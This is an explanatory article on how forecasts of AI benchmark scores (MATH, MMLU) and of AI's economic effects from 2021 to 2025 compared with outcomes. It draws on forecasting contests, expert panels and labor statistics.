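# How AI forecasts from 2021 to 2025 turned out: benchmark scores, jobs and productivity

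## The two kinds of forecast and how each is scored

AI forecasts come in two main kinds. Some predict what AI systems will be able to do, usually as a score on a test, and others predict how AI will affect jobs, productivity and economic growth. Between 2021 and 2025, forecasts of AI's abilities often seemed too low and forecasts of its economic effects too high. In mid-2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best AI system of June 2022 to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system solved 50%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that within one to five years, AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November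 2026, according to the Associated Press's *November jobs report* (2026).

The MATH forecast is a more certain miss than Amodei's, because the MATH question closed on a fixed date with an undisputed result, while Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030.

### Benchmarks: MATH and MMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters normally have to predict the state of the art, which is the best score any system has reached by a given date.

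*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In a typical problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of different colors and one pair of yellows. The system has to produce the answer itself, so guessing scores almost nothing. A program compares the system's answer with the correct one, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2, and gives no credit for good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

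Language models at the time (systems trained on large amounts of text) scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The team also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a broader test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. An easy question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). A professional law question asks whether, and on what ground, an encyclopedia seller can recover damages after he ignores a no-trespassing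 sign and is injured by an explosive charge under the driveway.

MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, got 43.9%. The team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile scores of human test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere. Nearly all the meaningful movement on MMLU therefore happens between 25% and 90%, whereas MATH starts close to zero, so a ten-point gain does not mean the same thing on both.

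### Scoring a probability forecast

A single-number forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A fuller forecast spreads probability over all the possible scores. Its median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. For a group, the median forecast is the middle answer. The 90% interval of a forecast runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, leaving a 5% chance of a result below it and a 5% chance of one above.

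The question is then resolved, or settled, by a rule published in advance. For MATH, the rule has to cover cases such as a system using a calculator or running a program that tries a thousand candidate answers. A high score with such help may not be the achievement the forecasters had in mind.

Take an invented case. The best system scores 30% on some benchmark today, and Ana has to forecast the best score a year from now. Her forecast looks like this:

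| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th (median) | 75th | 95th | 97th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 36% | 42% | 46% | 51% | 60% | 63% |

A year later the best score is 63%. The outcome lands at Ana's 97th percentile, 17 points above her median and outside her 90% interval. This is an underprediction: the outcome came in above the central forecast. (An overprediction is the reverse. Both turn up in practice. In a survey about 2025 that the research group Epoch AI scored, the median forecast was 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where the result was 82%, and 88% on a set of software repairs where the result was 80.9%.)

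One result is not enough to show that Ana's forecast was bad. She gave a 3% chance to a score above 63%, and events with a 3% chance do happen. If she forecasts ten unrelated questions with perfectly judged uncertainty, there is about a 26% chance that at least one outcome will be above her 97th percentile.

If four of the ten outcomes land above her 95th percentile, however, luck is a poor explanation, since well-judged forecasts would produce that only about once in a thousand tries. A run of small misses can also be telling, because if the forecasts are well judged, the chance of all ten outcomes landing above the median is 1 in 1,024. Misses in the same direction are evidence of bias, while large misses in both directions suggest that the forecaster's intervals are too narrow.

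This arithmetic assumes that the questions are unrelated, but AI benchmarks are usually related. One new model can raise the record on a dozen tests in a month, so ten missed forecasts from the same year may provide little more information than two or three.

Ana wants calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which she gives 70%, about 70% should occur. Contest organizers also want to reward honest probabilities. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* discusses the obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability *p* has an expected score of 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. That is largest when *p* = 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a "proper" rule, forecasters expect to do best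 by reporting the probability they believe. For example, if the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), the same person minimizes their expected penalty by reporting exactly 70%.

A group's forecast range depends on how its members' forecasts are combined. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 10th and 90th mark an 80% interval, which the Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the same survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes as the range that forecasters believe has an 80% chance of containing the true result. For US growth to 2030 in a world of rapid AI progress, the median of the economists' 10th percentiles was 1.2% a year and the median of their 90th percentiles was 5.5%. When the researchers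 averaged the economists' whole distributions instead, the range ran from 1.2% to 6.4%, so growth of 6% would count as a miss only under the first method.

### Why economic outcomes are harder to score

Karger and colleagues point out that forecasts of AI's economic effects are joint forecasts, which combine a view of what AI systems will be able to do with a view of diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use. Suppose someone expected 8% unemployment and the rate turns out to be 4%. The systems may have been weaker than expected, or they may have been strong enough but firms adopted them slowly, or adopted them quickly and kept their staff. The unemployment rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. Forecasts of benchmark scores mostly avoid this problem because the scores depend on capability and hardly at all on diffusion.

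Unemployment also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2026 the US rate fell from 4.1% to 4% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. The number of unemployed people barely changed, but the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and economists said retirement and tighter immigration may have shrunk the workforce. A job-loss forecast could therefore come true because of a recession rather than AI, or look false because people had left the labor force.

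Outcome data can change after publication. In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job gain from 60,000 to 3,000. A forecast of 50,000 would have looked accurate in October but not in December. A careful resolution rule therefore specifies which release will be used to score the forecast.

A contest on several benchmarks also yields several results a year, while a forecast of unemployment five years out yields only one. Judging calibration takes many results, so even a careful economic forecaster builds up a record slowly.

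### What can be wrong, and when

News reports often mix predictions about AI and work with other kinds of claims. One Miami Herald article carried a prediction, Amodei's warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, alongside two claims that were not predictions. These were a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that AI can already perform the work of 11.7% of the US labor market, and a count of nearly 55,000 layoffs in 2025 for which AI was the stated reason.

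The 11.7% figure is an **exposure estimate**. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Karger and colleagues describe Frey and Osborne's 2017 framework, which predates generative AI, as still the standard baseline for classifying occupations by exposure. Researchers can test an exposure estimate today by checking whether AI can do the tasks. Later employment figures cannot refute it, because it is not a prediction of how many people will lose their jobs or when.

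A **conditional scenario** describes what follows if something else happens first. It can be scored as right or wrong only if that condition comes true. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists to forecast the economy under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, so by their own estimate, their forecasts for it will probably never be scored.

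Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, produced a forecast of this type that people often quote without its conditions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that widespread adoption of AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years compared with what it would otherwise be. Scoring this forecast requires adoption to become widespread and someone to estimate what output would have been without it, which statistical offices do not publish.

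Longer narratives also belong in this category. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) classes AI 2027, a 2025 account of AI systems coming to automate AI research, as a scenario exercise. It recommends that decision-makers test their plans against several scenarios instead of choosing one.

Claims about capability can also be conditional. In their 2021 paper on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% accuracy if accuracy kept rising with model size along the existing trend. They called that size impractical. The following year, a system reached 50% at a tiny fraction of that size. The trend had not held, so the result did not make the conditional calculation wrong.

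A **dated prediction** names an event and a deadline, and it can be proved wrong once the deadline passes, provided that people agree on what the event was. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten, as a physician recalled in The New Republic. Hinton added that hospitals should stop training new radiologists. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The prediction failed as a forecast about employment. But Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and scoring that version would require a test that he never specified.

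Amodei's prediction is also hard to score. He said that AI *could* do these things, which strictly commits him to very little, and he has since changed how he describes the effects. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei spoke of automation in May 2026 as multiplying what workers produce, then in June spoke again of lasting job loss. It is fairest to judge the prediction by its 2025 wording and the latest date he gave. By that standard, 4% unemployment in late 2026 is evidence against the early part of the window, but the prediction could still come true in the later part.

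If a prediction has no deadline, people can always call it late rather than wrong. When no wave of AI layoffs came in 2026, Goldman Sachs called it delayed, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

A **registered probability** attaches a number to a question whose deadline and resolution rule were recorded in advance. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded public statements, includes one that comes close. Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but four in ten forecasts made at 0.6 should fail, so this result doesn't show that the probability was wrong. A single result almost never refutes a forecast of this kind. Each result can still be scored, but the forecasts have to be judged in bulk. The collection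 also graded a less precise forecast, Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The verdict was "mostly false", with the caveat that the uneven abilities of AI systems make the statement difficult to evaluate.

### Who makes the forecasts

Crowd platforms collect forecasts from many people and combine them. Metaculus specifies its questions in advance and publishes a community prediction, the median of users' forecasts weighted toward recent ones. Hypermind pays its forecasters for accuracy.

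Superforecasters are generalists who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues count only people who placed in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who had a very accurate record on the public site Good Judgment Open. Other writers use the word more loosely. Planned Obsolescence, for example, applies it to the 2021 Hypermind contestants.

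Domain experts are forecasters chosen for their professional knowledge of the subject, such as machine-learning researchers for benchmarks and economists for growth and employment. They leave less of a record than one might expect because, according to Planned Obsolescence, they rarely register predictions. The 69 economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues earned $100 an hour for completing long questionnaires with historical data in front of them.

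Company leaders mostly forecast in interviews. They see unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell, and Axios reports that critics call such warnings hype. Amodei said he wanted to jolt government and other AI companies into preparing. If such a warning works, the event may never happen, and the forecast will count as a miss.

Reporters also pick out striking statements, while extreme answers have little effect on a crowd's median. Some of the contrast between the MATH forecast and the job-loss prediction may arise because the first is a group's median and the second is one executive's warning. A fairer comparison uses the same people's answers to both kinds of question.

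## Forecasting contests on MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

The forecast of about 13% on MATH came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned from Hypermind in the summer of 2021. Steinhardt had helped create both MATH and MMLU. Contestants predicted the best scores as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on those two benchmarks and two computer vision tests. One, Something Something v2, measures how well a system recognizes what people are doing in short videos. The other measures adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by testing how often a system still names the right object after someone has altered the pixels to fool it.

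Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 over the four years. Steinhardt calculated that, with 60 to 70 participants, this came to about $20 per person for each forecast. Total prizes, including those for two questions about computing power, rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. If the 2022 prizes were split evenly among the questions, that year's MATH forecast was worth about $8 to the average contestant.

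The best published score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The contestants' combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022, then about 21%, 31% and 52% for the following three years.

Steinhardt thought these numbers were surprisingly high. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and he was not sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He decided that the forecasters were probably right and he was wrong. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong record on other forecasting platforms, was less willing to defer to the crowd and predicted slower progress on both MATH and MMLU. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, at least one person had told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI models could do.

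So a forecast that now looks low was optimistic compared with the other recorded forecasts. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even lower scores, but hardly any had recorded a forecast that could test this.

### The first results, June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
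| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the contestants' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, the contestants had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The two vision results were inside the intervals, though some way from the middle.

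Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because robustness to tampering is a safety property and seemed to be improving more slowly than capabilities. But a single shortfall of 3.8 points, within the forecast interval, is weak evidence of a general pattern.

The size of the MATH miss was also partly luck. Google published its 50.3% result on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the official record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the crowd's 2021 forecast of 21% for June 2023 would still have been too low, because Google's result would have counted toward that date.

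The record MMLU score had already passed the June 2022 forecast by December 2021, so timing does not explain the miss. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, at 60.0% that month. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022.

### How Google's Minerva reached 50%

Minerva set the MATH record. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it from PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model. The largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8% on MATH, barely above the old record.

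The team continued PaLM's training on 38.5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of technical text. About 21 billion came from scientific preprints and 17.5 billion from web pages with formulas. Programs that collect web text for AI training had often removed mathematical notation, but the Minerva team kept it, so equations such as *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup> appeared in full in the training data. With this extra training, the largest model's score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%.

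Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer. The team put four example problems with worked solutions before each new problem, and the model followed their step-by-step style. Steinhardt noted that this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems, and by roughly 5 to 25 points on other tasks.

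The rest of the gain came from voting, which raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. The largest model produced 64 solutions per problem instead of one, with some randomness in each, and submitted the most common final answer. Suppose 20 of the 64 attempts arrive at the correct answer, 18, while the other 44 are scattered over thirty different wrong answers. The system submits 18, even though most of its attempts failed. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so incorrect attempts usually don't agree on one answer.

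Lewkowycz and colleagues ran the same comparison on three sizes of model:

| Model size (parameters) | PaLM | With mathematical training (Minerva) | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Model size helped but was not the main factor. Without voting, the smallest Minerva beat a version of PaLM more than sixty times larger. With voting, the smallest Minerva scored twice what the contestants had forecast for the best system.

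The team also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1%. That was already higher than the crowd's forecast, but the contest counted only published scores, and the best of those was still 6.9%.

The contestants probably couldn't have foreseen this in detail, because most of the research on written-out reasoning and voting that the Minerva team drew on appeared after they had made their 2021 forecasts. But few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, so the contestants had reason to allow more for methods that nobody had thought of. Lifland similarly wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models.

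A jump this sudden could mean that the model had seen the answers. To check, the Google team took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had answered correctly with the largest majorities, since it was most likely to have memorized those. They searched the mathematical web pages in its training data and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or numbers of twenty problems, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals.

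A model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When the team read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems, they estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. A strict human marker might therefore have taken a few points off Minerva's 50.3%, which would still have left it far above 12.7%.

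### The second round, June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to register their own forecasts, and in July 2022 he registered his. He and his research group spent an hour on the forecasts, and *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning.

They used several methods to forecast the record MATH score for June 2023. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that pace it would have reached 85%. But progress on a new benchmark often slows after the first big jump, so Steinhardt guessed that it would run at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

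Adding up possible improvements to Minerva gave the same figure. The most promising was a better way of choosing among a model's attempts. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% by voting, but for at least 68% of the problems, its 256 attempts included a correct and properly reasoned solution. Picking out that solution each time would raise the score by up to 25 points, even if the model got no better at mathematics.

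However, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, based on how often laboratories had published major language models and mathematical systems. His median forecast was 71%, which he raised to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus community was at 74%.

For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that the two best systems had different strengths. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5% but scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a system that combined both strengths would gain about (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt allowed for further progress and chose a median of 82%, close to the Metaculus forecast.

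Hypermind's contestants forecast scores of 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. The MMLU forecast was lower than the score from combining two existing systems, and Steinhardt said at the time that it seemed too low.

In June 2023 the record was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places these results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own forecasts, which were slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. He judged that Metaculus had done a little better, because its forecasts were slightly higher and his larger error was underestimating MMLU.

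Hypermind did worst. Its MATH forecast was respectable, with a narrow range that included the result, but the MMLU result was far outside its range for the second year in a row. Its contestants could also revise their forecasts until August 14, four weeks after Steinhardt registered his. Overall, Steinhardt ranked the AI experts and superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament below Metaculus and above Hypermind.

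Steinhardt called his own forecasts and those of Metaculus well calibrated, but two results can't establish that. Outcomes at the 41st and 66th percentiles are consistent with good calibration, but a forecaster with needlessly wide intervals would get them too. Steinhardt acknowledged that the sample was small and argued that the reasoning behind the forecasts was a further test.

### Where the gain to 69.6% came from

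Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) set the new MATH record in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They fine-tuned GPT-4, meaning they trained the finished model further for a particular purpose. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement a year earlier, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecast.

| Source of improvement | What Steinhardt expected in July 2022 | His estimate of what it contributed |
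|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many attempts | 8 points, possibly 25 | 0 (the rules excluded it) |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4 points, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2 points, if anyone did it | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |
| Mathematical training data | About 5 points from adding more | −1, because there was less |

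The estimates sum to 18 points, a little short of the actual rise of 19.3.

The largest item, written-out reasoning, was partly an accident. The OpenAI team wanted solutions with one step per line so that people could check each step. They had the model solve MATH's training problems in that format, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. They did not intend this training to improve the model's mathematics. But a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%, so Steinhardt credited it with 8 points on MATH. He had foreseen gains from better reasoning, though he was mostly thinking of better prompts rather than extra training.

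Steinhardt concluded that he had identified most of the right sources of improvement and that their sizes were plausibly close to what he had expected. The second conclusion warrants some caution, because OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to measure each contribution separately. Steinhardt took the 4 points for a better balance of model size and data from his 2022 forecast, so their agreement with that forecast is not evidence that it was accurate. The mistakes he found are more informative. He had forgotten that newer models would learn from more data as well as being larger, and that a new model could be worse than its predecessor in some respects, as GPT-4 was in its amount of specialized mathematical training.

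The improvement he had ranked first also happened. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a separate model to judge solutions, and used it in place of voting. This raised the score to 78% on a representative subset of the test problems, but Steinhardt excluded the result because the training had used data that the contest rules did not allow.

If the eligibility rule had allowed the 78% score, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts would have been 4 or 5 points too low instead of about 4 points too high, so their errors would have been about the same size. Hypermind's July median would have been about 14 points too low instead of 5.5, so its respectable MATH result in 2023 depended on the rule.

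His reasoning about MMLU is easier to check. He had expected most of the improvement to come from better general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record with five example questions in its prompt and no training aimed at the benchmark. The record-setting run didn't use written-out reasoning or look up information, two methods he had also considered.

### Objections to the contest

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution a contestant could enter. In 2021, well before the first results, Lifland objected that he would have made all his ranges wider, and he asked readers to look mainly at his medians. If the limit forced contestants to express more certainty than they had, results outside their 90% intervals should not count heavily against them.

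This defense is reasonable for MMLU but not for MATH. Lifland later estimated a chance of about 40% that, without the limit, his interval would have included the 67.5% MMLU result, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd. On the MATH question, he had not gone up to the limit, and he was 90% sure that the 50.3% result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters with a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, using a tool without the software's limits. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. This also weakens the objection that Hypermind's contestants did badly because the prizes were too small to justify much thought.

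The website may also have distorted the forecasts by showing the current record next to the question. One contestant suspected that this pulled less informed forecasters toward low numbers, which would shift the medians as well as the widths. Nobody tested this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt wasn't a contestant and still expected lower scores than the crowd did.

A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 review asked whether Hypermind's second-round forecasts included old ones that people had never updated. This could explain some of the MMLU error, though probably not all of it, and that part would be due to how the platform combined forecasts rather than to its active forecasters. Hypermind also ran the MATH question, where the median forecast for June 2023 rose from about 21% in 2021 to 64.1% by July 2022, so most of the forecasts behind that median must have been recent.

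In August 2023, just after the second round closed, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs had scored 84.3% on MATH. One commenter on *AI forecasting two years in*, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, said that such results should not count, because the human test-takers had worked without calculators. Another reader replied that nothing in the text of the Metaculus question ruled out such results.

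Steinhardt seems to have assumed in 2022 that calculators were allowed, since he gave a 50% chance that someone would try one and treated it as a possible source of gains. The disagreement doesn't affect the first two rounds, because Minerva used no outside tools and the 84.3% score came too late for June 2023. It matters for later years, when a forecaster could be right about how well AI models reason and still get the record score wrong because a model used a tool.

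The main limit on the contest's value as evidence is that MATH and MMLU are closely related. Minerva set the MATH record and also raised the best score on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects by 20 points. In 2023 the overlap was almost complete because both records relied on GPT-4, so the second round was closer to one observation about GPT-4 than to two about forecasters.

The forecasts for different years don't add much independent evidence either. By June 2022, the best MATH score had already passed the 2021 forecasts for 2023 and 2024, so a single unexpected result showed that the forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all too low.

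When a commenter on his retrospective asked whether forecasters should now expect human-level AI sooner, Lifland advised against reading too much into so few results. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community made the opposite error and expected more progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

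He came 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, even though his forecasts for both benchmarks were far off. Contest rankings are a poor guide to accuracy here because they compare contestants with one another, and nearly everyone had made the same mistake.

### The 2021 forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Scores on MATH stayed well above the forecasts. The contestants had forecast about 31% for June 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) put the actual score that month at 90%. They had forecast 52% for June 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. By then the best systems scored above 97% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset that had become the usual version of the test. In 2021 Steinhardt had extended the crowd's trend to about 80% by 2028 and called the idea wild, but AI systems reached that score about four years early.

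*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (HunterJay, 2024) compared the 2021 forecasts for 2024 with the scores in summer 2024. The forecasts were far too low on MATH and MMLU, but somewhat too high on adversarial robustness and video recognition. In 2022, video recognition scores had been slightly ahead of the forecast.

HunterJay took the comparison as evidence that AI had improved more in the three years to 2024 than in the three years before. That is a fair reading for language models, which the contestants underestimated even though they had already expected progress on MATH to speed up. The vision results do not support extending it to AI as a whole, because the contestants were, if anything, a little too optimistic on the two vision tests.

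Forecasts made after Minerva were much more accurate. In July 2022 the Metaculus community's median forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 83%, about 7 points below the eventual score, whereas the 2021 contestants had been almost 60 points too low. Some of that improvement came from the higher starting point, because once the record stood at 50%, no sensible forecast could be 60 points too low.

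## Expert and superforecaster panels on AI capability, 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Steinhardt ranked between Metaculus and Hypermind, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts, answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well have distinctive views about the long run.

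Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling their forecasts. They earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### AI questions in the 2022 tournament

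By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on MATH, MMLU, the International Mathematical Olympiad and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
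|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute's summary gives no formula for these percentages. They probably represent the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since almost nobody would give much chance to one exact score.

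On this reading, the experts' misses were mild. The three benchmark results fell inside an 80% interval for their forecasts, and the Olympiad result fell just outside it. The superforecasters did worse. The MATH and MMLU results fell just outside an 80% interval for their forecasts, and the Olympiad result fell outside a 90% interval. Hypermind's 2021 contestants had missed by more on MATH and MMLU.

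But all the misses were in the same direction. If the superforecasters had judged their uncertainty well and the four questions were unrelated, the chance of every result landing in the top 20.1% of their forecasts would be about 1 in 600. On the same assumptions, the chance of every result landing in the top 43.5% of the experts' forecasts would be about 1 in 28. Both probabilities are too low because the benchmarks are related.

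The XPT participants also had less excuse than the Hypermind contestants for being surprised by the MATH results. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the benchmark in the tournament's first weeks, and participants had four months to take it into account.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Participants made the opposite error about climate technology, overpredicting progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

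Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better record on the AI questions may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology in their own field, as well as knowledge of AI. But the AI experts and the climate experts were probably mostly different people. The superforecasters are easier to compare across the two subjects, because the same group of generalists underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in green technology.

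One plausible explanation is that setting a benchmark record takes fewer steps than capturing carbon dioxide at scale. A single laboratory can set a record by training one model and publishing its score. To capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, companies have to raise money, get permits, build plants and find customers. Forecasters may have judged that a technology would work but underestimated how long it takes to build and sell it. If so, forecasts of AI's economic effects could go wrong in the same way, since they also depend on how quickly a technology spreads.

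The analogy is limited, though, because it rests on only two cases, hydrogen and carbon capture. Both need heavy equipment at every site, whereas a firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out.

### Accuracy across all the resolved questions

Experts had a lead on AI, but across the whole tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

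Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, but it did not beat the trend algorithm, and the evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm was weak.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the mix of questions, many of which asked about rare events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore does not show that extrapolating past trends is the best way to forecast AI. Assuming no change works well for the use of nuclear weapons but very badly for the MATH benchmark, where the record rose from 50% to 90% in two years.

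The organizers also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. A superforecaster's failure to foresee the Olympiad result is therefore a weak reason to dismiss that person's low estimate of the risk from AI. The test is crude, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI. An overall accuracy score wouldn't show that someone was excellent on AI but mediocre on bioweapons.

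The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Others cover labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services, so the tournament's economic forecasts have not yet been scored.

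### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and so can track how their views change, unlike a one-time tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

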